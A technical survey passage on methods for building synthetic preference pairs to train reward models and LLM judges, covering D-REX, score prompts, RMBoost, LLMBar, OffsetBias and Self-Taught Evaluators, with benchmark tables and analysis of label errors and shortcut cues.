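Correcting the spacing barely helped on D-REX's own cloned runs. On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better runs, while on Ant it required both better runs and corrected spacing. Policies trained on the full method's rewards scored 87.5% higher on average than D-REX's.

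Even the order of the levels can be wrong. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that noise does little harm while a robot is idle and much more during a difficult maneuver. Some behavior is also worse than random, since a robot that should run forward does worse by running backward than by twitching in place. They tried replacing noise with policies weakened in other ways, such as a penalty on the size of the network's weights. On one task the policy performed well with the penalty set to 1 or 100 but acted randomly at 10. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes a similar objection to D-REX, that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

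### Asking for a score out of 10

A developer can ask a language model for a response of a given quality. *Just Say What You Want* uses two prompt prefixes, one for "a top-notch response" worth 10 out of 10 and one for "a good response" with a lower score. A version of Mistral-7B writes both responses and is then trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization.

The researchers repeated this for three rounds, each time using the newly trained model as the generator. They raised the score requested for the rejected response from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (another passage says 9), so that the pairs became harder as the model improved. Each prompt yields only one pair per round, but the same method could produce a full series.

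On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rates were:

| Training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected score raised each round | 21.5% | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Rejected score fixed at 3 | 21.5% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |

The rising scores account for about half of the total gain, though a final difference of 2.2 points is small for a benchmark of 805 questions. Results on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, didn't improve. The comparison method, in which the model judges its own responses, finished at 19.7%, probably because a small model is a poor judge. Mistral-7B gave about 80% of responses a 4 on a five-point scale.

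The method depends on the model writing a worse answer when asked for a lower score. The paper offers a proof that it will, but the proof assumes that the model's implicit scores are centered on true quality, which is the point in doubt. The better evidence is that a separate reward model gave higher scores, on average, to responses written for higher requested scores.

Even if average quality rises with the requested score, a response written to score 6 can be better than one written to score 8. Suppose quality varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1, and each step in the requested score raises the average by 0.5. By the formula in the RLCD appendix, the label is right for 64% of pairs one step apart, 76% of pairs two steps apart and 86% of pairs three steps apart. A series of four responses contains three pairs one step apart, two pairs two steps apart and one pair three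 steps apart, so about 72% of its labels are right. Dropping the adjacent pairs, much as D-REX did with close noise levels, raises this to 79% but discards half the pairs.

Wrong labels on close pairs can harm a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training a small reward model. The model changed its preference on 40% of pairs when they reversed the pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 23% when they reversed those with the largest margins. Reversing every close label is harsher than the scattered mistakes that score prompts would cause, but those mistakes would also fall mostly on close pairs.

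Models don't always write at the level requested. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares essays that four models wrote for assigned school levels. The model-written essays averaged 67 for elementary school, 76 for middle school and 73 for high school, while real students' averages rose from 43 to 54 to 64. There were only eight model-written essays per level, but the models plainly had trouble writing like weaker students. A more detailed request may help. The prompt in *SWIM* (2026), a method for simulating student writing, gives a score for each of several traits, such as organization and word choice, along with the rubric's description of writing at that score.

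Score prompts also leave artifacts. Responses sometimes opened with phrases like "here is a 10-score answer", which the researchers removed with a text filter. The filter can't catch subtler traces, such as a difference in tone between an answer meant to be "top-notch" and one meant to be merely "good".

### RMBoost: writing the second response from the first

In RMBoost, a method from Shen and colleagues, PaLM 2-L first answers the prompt normally. A second response is then assigned a label, better or worse than the first, and the model writes it with the first response in view. The instructions define several aspects of quality, such as coherence, accuracy and coverage for summaries, and tell the model to choose a few of them to change. Optionally, an AI judge then filters out pairs that don't fit their labels.

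In one example, the prompt is a Reddit post about a tow truck. The writer's parents had called AAA, the American motoring association, but a police officer told them to move the car immediately and called an unknown company, which charged $115. The first summary covers all of this. The worse one repeats it almost word for word but leaves out AAA and the order to move the car. It is also shorter, so a reward model could rank this pair by length.

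The close link between its two responses gives RMBoost an advantage over RLCD. The first response is an ordinary sample, so the instructions distort only the second, whereas RLCD's prompts distort both. Shen and colleagues estimated weights that measure this distortion, where ordinary pairs have a weight of 1, and RMBoost's weights were closer to 1 than RLCD's. Chosen responses were usually longer than rejected ones under both methods, but RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the real data.

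RMBoost's measured advantage over RLCD is modest. In twelve comparisons, covering four reward models on three datasets, RMBoost did better in seven, worse in four and tied in one when only synthetic pairs were used. When the synthetic pairs were added to human-labeled or other original data, RMBoost did better in eleven, mostly by less than two percentage points, and tied in one.

| Training data for the smallest Gemini model | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
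|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Original pairs + RLCD | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original pairs + RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |
| Original pairs + RMBoost without aspect definitions | 63.7% | 88.3% | 75.8% |

Without the definitions of quality, adding RMBoost pairs gave no improvement on QA Feedback, a question-answering dataset. The AI judge's filter mattered much less. Removing it led to a loss of at most 1.2 points, which suggests that most second responses were better or worse as instructed.

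### A four-step series

Shen and colleagues made only pairs, but a developer could feed each worse response back in to get a series. For example, each step could add one false detail to an answer to "Who first climbed Mount Everest, and how high is it?"

| | Response | New error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit, on May 29, 1953. Everest is 8,849 meters high. | None |
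| B | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit, on May 28, 1953. Everest is 8,849 meters high. | Date |
| C | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit, on May 28, 1953. Everest is 8,489 meters high. | Height |
| D | George Mallory and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit, on May 28, 1953. Everest is 8,489 meters high. | Climber |

A series of $n$ responses yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so A through D yield six, with the earlier response preferred in each. These labels are more likely to be correct than those from score prompts, because each response keeps all the earlier errors and adds another. Other kinds of edits could still make the order wrong. For example, cutting a sentence from a summary might improve it.

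The steps are very uneven. B is wrong by one day about something the user didn't ask, while D gets the main answer wrong. As with noise levels, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for how serious each error is. If the scores of A and D are 6 apart, the loss over the six pairs is lowest when the gaps between successive responses are about 1.9, 2.1 and 1.9, whatever the errors are. A network trained on many series could still learn that some errors are worse than others, but only if the errors appear at different steps in different series.

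A reward model could also get all six pairs right by subtracting one point per edit. It scores each response alone, so it has to detect the edits in B without comparing B with A. Here only their falsehood reveals the edits, so detecting them would require knowledge of the facts. Even then, the model might only count errors, and score an answer that names the wrong climber above one with two trivial slips. Other edits leave traces that build up. If each step deletes something, the responses get steadily shorter, and all six pairs train the reward model to score longer responses higher.

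Checking for this requires responses whose quality doesn't match their number of edits, such as one with a single serious error and one with three harmless rewordings. Crome's tie pairs are a control of the second kind. D-REX's comparison with a survival reward had a similar purpose, since it measured how well a crude cue worked without any other knowledge of the task.

### Graded lists in 2025 and 2026

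Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, built sets of five explanations for why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. People wrote the best explanation in each set, and fixed templates produced the other four, labeled good, fair, poor and nonsense. Each set yields ten pairs of a better and a worse explanation. Ideally the same generator would write every response, but here only the best one has a human author.

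They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with ListNet, which trains on the whole list at once. ListNet turns the assigned quality scores $y_i$ and the model's scores $f_i$ into probabilities and minimizes the mismatch between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_f(i), \qquad P_y(i) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad P_f(i) = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

This loss is lowest when the gaps between the model's scores equal the gaps between the assigned scores. It therefore solves the spacing problem if somebody can say how far apart the responses should be. With RoBERTa, a small model, the rank correlation with the assigned scores was 0.92 for ListNet and 0.55 for Bradley-Terry. A model that wrote explanations made errors 9% of the time after reinforcement learning with ListNet rewards and 18% of the time with Bradley-Terry rewards.

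The near-perfect rankings are weak evidence that the reward models learned to recognize good explanations. One nonsense template is a fixed sentence about penguin migration and umbrellas, and a fair one is "The premise supports the hypothesis." A model can memorize these. Four larger models ranked the lists perfectly, and Bailleux and colleagues call the version with clearly separated scores "too easy". They made the task harder by drawing each score at random from overlapping ranges, but this only adds noise to the labels, because the explanations are as easy to tell apart as before. Their scoring formula also adds points for words like "because" and "therefore", so it rewards a surface feature. They acknowledge that templates may not capture the variety of real errors.

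The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, argues against inserting errors into responses. It cites several studies in which reward models learned the patterns that distinguish edited responses from originals and then generalized poorly. The team instead sampled several responses to each prompt and had other models check them against a known answer. Correct, properly formatted responses ranked first, wrong but properly formatted ones second, and wrong, badly formatted ones last. Because none of the responses were edited, a reward model could not learn to rank them by counting edits. However, the ranking still separates wrong responses by format alone, and the method needs questions with known answers.

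## LLMBar and OffsetBias: a good answer to a similar but different question

The altered-instruction method, which uses a good answer to a different question as the rejected response, began as a way to test judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

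LLMBar was built because the labels in earlier tests were often a matter of taste. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and a question about having lunch was labeled better than one about attending a meeting. Human annotators agree with each other 63% to 66% of the time on two earlier datasets and 94% of the time on LLMBar.

### The LLMBar subsets

The Natural subset has 100 pairs from existing preference data, which the researchers edited or dropped until one response was clearly better. In the other 319 pairs, called Adversarial, the wrong response tends to be the more polished one. They come from four sources:

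- Neighbor (134 pairs). A search finds the most similar instruction in the same dataset, skipping any that are too close to the original. A weak model, LLaMA-7B with instruction training, answers the original. The wrong response is the dataset's own answer to the neighboring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.
- GPTInst (92 pairs). GPT-4 writes the altered instruction and ChatGPT answers it.
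- GPTOut (47 pairs). There is no altered instruction. GPT-4 receives the original one, along with a request for a response that looks right but doesn't help. Most of its attempts were either correct after all or obviously wrong.
- Manual (46 pairs). The researchers wrote these themselves, taking ideas from the other three subsets.

One Neighbor pair started from the instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The search returned "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" LLaMA-7B wrongly answered the original with "144", so the researchers changed it to 96. The other response explains in two sentences that the area is $6s^2$. It is longer and more instructive, but it doesn't give the number the user asked for.

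For GPTInst, GPT-4 is prompted to write a new instruction whose correct answer looks as much as possible like a correct answer to the original without being one. For example, it changed "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" to ask about "bigger fish to fry", and the wrong response correctly explains this more familiar idiom. GPT-4 usually just replaced a phrase with a related one, so these changes are less varied than those in Neighbor.

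The researchers then kept only the hard pairs. Four ChatGPT-based judges evaluated each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They found the wrong cube answer in a manual check afterward.

ChatGPT's scores of 17.9% on Neighbor and 29.3% on GPTInst therefore partly result from the selection. Two existing reward models played no part in the selection, so their scores are more informative. The one trained on human labels scored 38.1% on Neighbor and 30.4% on GPTInst, and the one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9% and 20.7%. Both scored well below chance, which means they usually preferred the polished answer that addressed the wrong question. On GPTOut they scored 51.1% and 59.6%. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on Neighbor with a plain prompt and 85.4% when it first wrote its own answer and a list of criteria.

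LLMBar later became part of RewardBench, where it supplies 419 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard. A reward model trained on altered instructions therefore has an advantage in that category, and so does a judge trained with Self-Taught Evaluators, a method that trains the judge in repeated rounds.

### From test to training data

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used LLMBar's method to make training pairs. They had found six biases that lead judges to choose the worse answer, including preferences for long answers, for specific details such as citations, and for familiar facts over what the instruction asks. For example, when one answer said that exercise can help with mental health symptoms and another said that a 2019 study found it can even cure them, several judges preferred the second.

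They first tried asking GPT-4 for wrong answers that would appeal to a particular habit, but had trouble getting answers of the right difficulty. They report that asking for a type of error worked better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They therefore left GPT-4 to add the appealing features on its own.

In the off-topic method, GPT-4 alters an instruction using a nearly verbatim copy of LLMBar's GPTInst prompt, then checks that the two instructions are different requests. The chosen response to the original instruction comes from GPT-3.5 or the source dataset. GPT-4 answers the altered instruction, and its answer becomes the rejected response.

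One instruction asks for ten things people can do to conserve energy, and the chosen response lists ten short tips. GPT-4 changed the instruction to ask for ten ways households can use less water, and its answer to that became the rejected response. It opens with "Certainly!" and explains each tip in a sentence or two. The rejected response is still partly on topic, since both lists recommend shorter showers.

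### A provenance cue that points the wrong way

These pairs deliberately depart from the ideal of having one model write both responses. The stronger model always writes the rejected response, so a learner that prefers GPT-4's style gets the pair wrong. Park and colleagues wanted to counteract existing preference data, in which GPT-4 often wrote the chosen responses. They also deliberately made the rejected responses longer.

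The toy model of two features can show how much a few such pairs matter. Let $w_q$ be the weight on quality and $w_s$ the weight on polish, and suppose that the chosen response is always one unit better. If it is also one unit more polished in every pair, the two weights grow together, and a polished wrong answer gets the same score as a plain right one. Now suppose that in a share $f$ of the pairs, the rejected response is the more polished one. Once the margins are large, the updates to $w_s$ from the two kinds of pairs cancel when

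$$(1-f)\,e^{-(w_q+w_s)} = f\,e^{-(w_q-w_s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With $f = 0.1$, the weight on polish levels off at about 1.1 while the weight on quality keeps growing. When $w_q$ reaches 4, the model gives a plain but correct answer about a 0.95 probability of beating a polished but wrong one, up from 0.5. A tenth of the data is enough to cause this change because the Bradley-Terry loss produces the largest updates on pairs that the model gets wrong.

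A matched pair from one generator would not change $w_s$, so it could not undo a preference learned from other data. A pair with a reversed cue can undo it, but such pairs must be balanced against the rest of the data. If $f$ is more than one half, $w_s$ becomes negative and the model penalizes polish. Park and colleagues warn of this and recommend the dataset only as a supplement to others.

### Five requested faults

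The second method keeps the original instruction and asks GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus for a response with one of five faults: a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing necessary part, or a slight deviation from the instruction. The chosen response comes from the source dataset, so the two responses again have different authors.

All five prompts begin with nearly the same wording as LLMBar's GPTOut prompt. Each then gives an example answer to "Describe a type of bird" and has the model explain its planned fault before writing the response. The wrong-fact example describes the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea. The examples for a missing part and for deviation use the same text, a general description of birds rather than of one type, so the five categories overlap.

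In a finished pair about opening an online store, the rejected response gives mostly sensible steps but starts with the claim that the owner needs a physical shop. In another, the user asks what "He was a beacon of hope" means, and the rejected response is about lighthouses.

A model asked for a wrong answer sometimes gives a right one, so the researchers had GPT-4 read each instruction with its intended wrong response and answer yes or no to whether the response was correct. They discarded the responses it judged correct. To filter out easy pairs, they then had GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preference data compare the two responses in each pair, and discarded the pairs that both judges got right.

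Together these steps removed about 60% of the generated items. Of the remaining 8,504 pairs, 3,062 are off-topic and 5,442 are erroneous. GPT-4 wrote the rejected response in 7,460 pairs and Claude in the other 1,044.

The difficulty filter probably also concentrates labeling errors. If a supposedly bad response is actually the better one, good judges will choose it, and the filter will keep the pair as difficult. If 5% of the pairs are mislabeled, and the filter removes half of the correctly labeled ones but none of the mislabeled ones, then 9.5% of the remaining pairs are mislabeled. LLMBar's filter carries the same risk, but people checked every surviving pair, whereas OffsetBias relied on GPT-4.

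### Gains for the judge

Park and colleagues trained two judges from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one on about 268,000 items of existing preference data and the other on the same data plus OffsetBias. The table compares their accuracy with GPT-4o's. HHH is a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench labels come from people who compared chatbot answers.

| Test | Source of the wrong response | Without OffsetBias | With OffsetBias | GPT-4o |
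|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | Altered instruction | 64.2% | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | Altered instruction | 73.4% | 91.8% | 86.4% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | Request for a bad answer | 59.6% | 60.6% | 74.5% |
| LLMBar Manual | Researchers | 57.6% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| LLMBar Natural | Existing data | 81.5% | 86.5% | 96.5% |
| HHH | Existing data | 84.6% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| MT-Bench | Ordinary chatbot answers | 73.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% |

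The gains are largest, at 17 and 18 points, on the two subsets that use altered instructions. These are also the only rows in which the small judge beats GPT-4o, which suggests that it learned something specific to that construction. The gains on the Natural subset, HHH and MT-Bench are 4 to 5 points, but they are more valuable because those tests were not built with the OffsetBias method.

GPTOut is the exception. Accuracy on it rose by only one point, even though it uses almost the same request as the second OffsetBias method. With only 47 pairs the result is imprecise, but it gives no sign that the judge had learned to recognize answers written under that prompt.

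The researchers also trained judges with each method left out. Pooling the subset scores of the judge trained without OffsetBias gives a baseline for comparison:

| Pairs added to the ordinary data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Off-topic only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Erroneous only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

(MT-Bench here also includes comparisons labeled by GPT-4.)

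In this experiment, training on responses to altered instructions mainly taught the judge to recognize such responses. These off-topic pairs account for the improvement on LLMBar but did little for the other tests. The erroneous pairs account for nearly all of the improvement on HHH and MT-Bench, but by themselves produced none on LLMBar. The off-topic set is smaller, which may explain some of the difference, but not why it helped so much on LLMBar alone.

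The MT-Bench results are also evidence against the judge having simply learned to reject GPT-4's style. GPT-4 is one of the six models whose answers appear in MT-Bench, and people often preferred its answers, so a judge biased against them should have lost accuracy.

### Mixed results for the reward model

To build their reward model, Park and colleagues trained a new model on about 71,500 pairs from the training data of an existing one, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, plus the OffsetBias pairs. They then merged the two models' weights equally to limit how much the original would forget. On RewardBench, Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, Reasoning from 86.4% to 90.6% and Safety from 87.8% to 89.0%, while Chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Most of the gain in Chat Hard is again on LLMBar pairs. Park and colleagues report no result for a merged model trained without the OffsetBias pairs, so the retraining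 and merging may account for some of the changes.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested both versions on a wider range of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9% | 64.8% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| JudgeBench, mostly checkable answers | 59.9% | 63.5% |
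| RM-Bench, subtle errors and style changes | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| RMB, GPT-4 ratings checked by people | 70.2% | 57.8% |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.1% |

The reward model got better at identifying correct answers, even on tests unrelated to altered instructions, but worse at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 prefer. A reversed style cue would produce this pattern, because polish is a distraction when only one answer is correct but part of what people vote for when both are acceptable. The losses of 12 points on RMB and 4 points on the human votes add up to more than the gains on the other five benchmarks.

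A small test by Park and colleagues shows the same unevenness. The reward model's correct judgments rose from 7 to 14 on 17 pairs in which the wrong answer was much longer, but fell from 11 to 7 on 12 pairs in which the wrong answer appealed to familiar knowledge.

When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on OffsetBias alone, it averaged 57.9%, compared with 69.4% for the best single dataset they tried. It scored 51.3% on the human votes, about the same as guessing.

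### OffsetBias in reward models from 2025 and 2026

Some recent reward models still train on OffsetBias, usually because it is part of a popular mix. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2024) combined seven public datasets into about 80,000 pairs, including all 8,504 from OffsetBias. OffsetBias therefore made up about a tenth of the total, close to the share that Park and colleagues had used.

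Skywork's models score high on RewardBench 2's focus domain, which uses altered instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original mix scored 96.2% on focus and 62.8% on mathematics, while Claude Opus 4 scored 86.2% and 74.9%. The Skywork model was trained on about 3,000 pairs built the same way, which makes it more plausible that its focus score partly reflects that training, although the domains still differ in subject.

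*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with a cleaned version of the mix and then expanded to 26 million pairs, so OffsetBias can make up only about 0.03% of the final set. *RM-R1* (2025), which trains judges to reason before giving a verdict, also used the mix but dropped a different part, about 30% of the total. In that part, every rejected response contained a stray marker that opens a chat turn and no chosen response did, so a model could have labeled all of those pairs correctly from the marker alone.

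*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) took safety pairs from the mix. The OffsetBias reward model still serves as a baseline, for instance in *WildReward* (2026). Other projects don't use the mix. *AdaJudge* (2026), for example, trains its reward models only on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 pairs labeled by people.

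## Self-Taught Evaluators: training a judge without human labels

OffsetBias took its chosen and rejected responses from different writers. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) also used altered instructions, but had a single model write both responses. The Meta researchers wanted to improve Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge without human preference labels. They trained it in repeated rounds, mostly on judgments it had written itself.

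### The training loop

1. Select the prompts. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers had another model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, sort its prompts into 15 categories, and kept 20,582 that involve reasoning because they expected these to be hard.
2. Write the chosen response. Mixtral answers each prompt in the ordinary way.
3. Write the rejected response. Mixtral now sees the user's instruction together with the chosen response. The prompt asks for a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and then for a high-quality answer to it that is "not a good response to the original user question". Mixtral writes the altered instruction and its answer in one pass.
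4. Sample judgments. A judge compares the two responses 15 times, each time writing out its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers keep one judgment at random from those that favor the chosen response. If there are none, they discard the pair.
5. Fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the judgments they kept. They balance the data so that the first and the second response win equally often, which stops the judge from gaining anything by favoring a position.
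6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the new judge. Mixtral supplies the judgments for the first round and the latest Llama judge supplies them after that. Each round starts again from the original Llama weights.

The judge learns to imitate written comparisons that ended in the expected verdict. It doesn't produce a score, so its training doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss. As the judge improves, its verdicts should match more of the labels, so the training set can grow from round to round.

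### One pair from start to finish

In one of the paper's training examples, a user typed "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". In the chosen response, Mixtral divides 4,200 by 12,000 and gives a percentage difference of 35%. The rejected response has the same calculation but calls the result a percentage increase. The paper doesn't print the altered instruction, but it presumably asked for the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200.

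The judge scores the responses on five criteria. Both get full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula. On "contextual understanding" the chosen response gets 4 out of 5 and the rejected one gets 3, so the judge prefers the chosen response. This matches the label, so the judgment goes into the training set.

This pair is a tie. If anything, the rejected response names the calculation better, since "percentage difference" often means the gap divided by the average of the two numbers, which here would be about 30%. Other alterations would have worked, such as "What is 16,200 minus 12,000?", because the correct answer to that question, 4,200, is clearly not what the user wanted.

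The rejected response follows the chosen one almost word for word, which removes most differences in length and style. But the chosen response labels its formula "Percentage Difference", while the rejected one uses "Percentage Calculation", which hardly anyone would write. Mixtral seems to have swapped the word just to make the text different. The judge then gives this label as its reason for the lower mark. Mixtral wrote both responses, so the judge can't tell them apart by author. But Mixtral wrote them under different prompts, and in this example the training rewards the judge for noticing a trace of the second prompt.

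### Results on RewardBench

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3-70B | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Round 1 | 83.9% | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Round 2 | 86.0% | 97.5% | 75.4% | 89.5% | 81.7% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 97.2% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| Round 4 | 87.7% | 98.0% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 82.2% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |

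A majority vote over 32 judgments raises the final score to 88.7%. GPT-4 scored 84.3%.

The 75.4% in the top row is slightly too low for this comparison. It uses Lambert and colleagues' original formula, which also included a fifth group of older test sets at half weight. The other rows are plain averages of the four categories, and the untrained model scores 76.1% when averaged the same way. The gain is therefore about 12 points instead of 13. Chat Hard accounts for roughly half of it and Safety for nearly all the rest.

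Accuracy on reasoning hardly improves, although every training prompt came from the reasoning category. It peaks at 83.9% in the third round and ends at 81.0%. The final judge's accuracy still depends on the order of the responses, at 85.5% when the better response comes first and 91.1% when it comes second.

Wang and colleagues ran the same loop on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. The judge trained on these human labels scored 87.0% overall in its best round, compared with 88.3% for the judge trained on synthetic pairs. This suggests that human labels weren't needed for a high overall score, although the synthetic pairs' lead came from the Chat Hard category, where they scored 84.2% and the human labels at most 77.2%. On the other three categories, the synthetic pairs averaged 89.7% and the human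 labels 91.3% in their third round.

### The overlap with Chat Hard

Chat Hard is the category most likely to make this method look better than it is. According to the breakdown by Lambert and colleagues, 419 of its 456 pairs (92%) come from LLMBar and the other 37 from MT-Bench. LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst subsets supply 226 pairs, about half the category. In these pairs the wrong response answers a similar but different instruction, and the judge had trained on thousands of pairs of the same kind.

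The rise from 58.9% to 84.2% equals about 115 more correct verdicts. At least 78 of these must be on LLMBar pairs, even if the judge went from all wrong to all right on the MT-Bench pairs. The paper doesn't report the subsets separately, so the altered-instruction pairs may account for most of the gain or only for their proportional share.

An experiment with other training pairs shows that the construction alone doesn't produce the gain. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model for one round on each of four sources:

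| Training pairs | Source of the rejected response | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| WildChat reasoning prompts | Altered instruction | 70.6% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| WildChat coding prompts | Altered instruction | 55.9% | 85.3% | 79.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Natural error | 58.8% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | Human label | 55.4% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

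The coding pairs came from the same altering procedure, but they lowered Chat Hard by 3 points. If the judge had learned to detect a general trace of the altering prompt, the coding pairs should have helped too. It more likely learned to check whether a prose answer addresses the question, which is a real skill but also what most of Chat Hard measures. The figures would also fit a judge that detects a trace found only in prose, such as an oddly substituted phrase.

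### Tests unlike the training pairs

The Safety category pairs refusals with compliant answers and has nothing like an altered instruction, so a 22-point gain there can't come from recognizing how the training pairs were built. The altered instructions don't explain the gain either, because every source in the table, including school mathematics, raised Safety by at least 10 points. Practice at judging seems to improve this category whatever the pairs contain.

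The results also depend on which model writes the judgments. In the first round, Safety was 85.7% when Mixtral judged its own responses but 72.8% when Llama judged the same responses, while Chat Hard stayed about the same. Safety was back up to 85.0% when Llama judged its own responses, so the drop isn't simply due to Llama's judgments being poor training data. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

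HelpSteer2 provides a better test, since its responses are ordinary and people rated them. The judge's accuracy on the validation set rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, or from 56.5% to 60.6% when a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. These gains are much smaller than on Chat Hard, but they are good evidence that the judge learned something beyond the perturbation.

On MT-Bench, agreement with human judges rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and all of the gain came in the first round. There was little room to improve, as GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. Between the untrained model and the final round, agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions, but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing. The category figures vary by several points between rounds, so they are only suggestive, but they resemble the results for the OffsetBias reward model,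 which got better at finding correct answers and worse at predicting matters of taste.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested a stronger version of the Self-Taught Evaluator on three other benchmarks. This version scored 90.0% on RewardBench. The closest comparison without the judge training is Llama-3.1-70B. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

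| Benchmark | Untrained Llama-3.1-70B | Self-Taught Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, subtle errors and style changes | 64.9% | 73.6% |
| FollowBenchEval, instructions with several constraints | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| JudgeBench, right and wrong answers to hard questions | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The most damaging result is on JudgeBench, where the trained judge did slightly worse than the untrained model. In the part of the benchmark used here, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair while trying to answer correctly, so the errors are natural and the judge can't use authorship to pick the better response. FollowBenchEval also takes both responses from one model, but it has only 205 pairs, so the gain there is about five more correct verdicts. The clear improvement on RM-Bench shows that training did more than teach the judge to spot off-topic answers, but training didn't help the judge find mistakes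 in difficult reasoning.

The pairs may explain this. A rejected response is usually worse because it answers a different question, so the judge can often reach the right verdict by comparing each response with the question, and rarely has to check a calculation. In RewardBench's Reasoning category and in JudgeBench, both responses address the right problem, but one gets it wrong.

### Asking directly for a bad response

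An obvious alternative to altering the instruction is to ask the model for a bad answer to the original one. Wang and colleagues tried this, keeping the reasoning prompts and the rest of the training the same. The resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for the judge trained with altered instructions. Both scores are well above the untrained model's, so even the cruder method improved the judge.

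The difference of 3.1 points is probably more than noise. The paper gives scores of 83.5%, 83.8% and 83.9% in different places for what appears to be one round of the main method, so such runs seem to vary by less than a point. The difference is harder to interpret, because the paper reports only the overall score for the cruder method. A gap of about 12 points in Chat Hard alone would produce it. That category has 226 pairs with altered instructions but only 47 from GPTOut, the LLMBar subset made by asking directly for an unhelpful response, so it favors the winning method.

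There are also good reasons to expect altering the instruction to work better than asking for a bad response. A model asked to write badly may exaggerate the fault or refuse to answer seriously, and a judge can reject such a response without using the question. A good answer to a different question has no such obvious flaw. The methods overlap, though, because the altering prompt also tells Mixtral to avoid a good answer to the original instruction. The OffsetBias results on HHH and MT-Bench suggest that asking for flawed answers works better, but its requests for specific errors were more controlled than a general request for a bad answer.

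### Wrong labels and the 15-judgment filter

A constructed label can be wrong in two ways. The rejected response may still answer the original prompt, as in the percentage example, especially if the prompt was broad or the change slight. The chosen response may also be wrong, since Mixtral wrote it in a single attempt, the prompts were selected to be hard, and nobody checked it against an answer key. In that case, an incorrect answer to the original prompt can be labeled better than a correct answer to a similar one, which is defensible but teaches the judge to put relevance ahead of accuracy.

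The only safeguard is the rule that at least one of 15 judgments must agree with the label, which is a very weak requirement. If a single judgment agrees with probability $p$, and the judgments are independent, the pair survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

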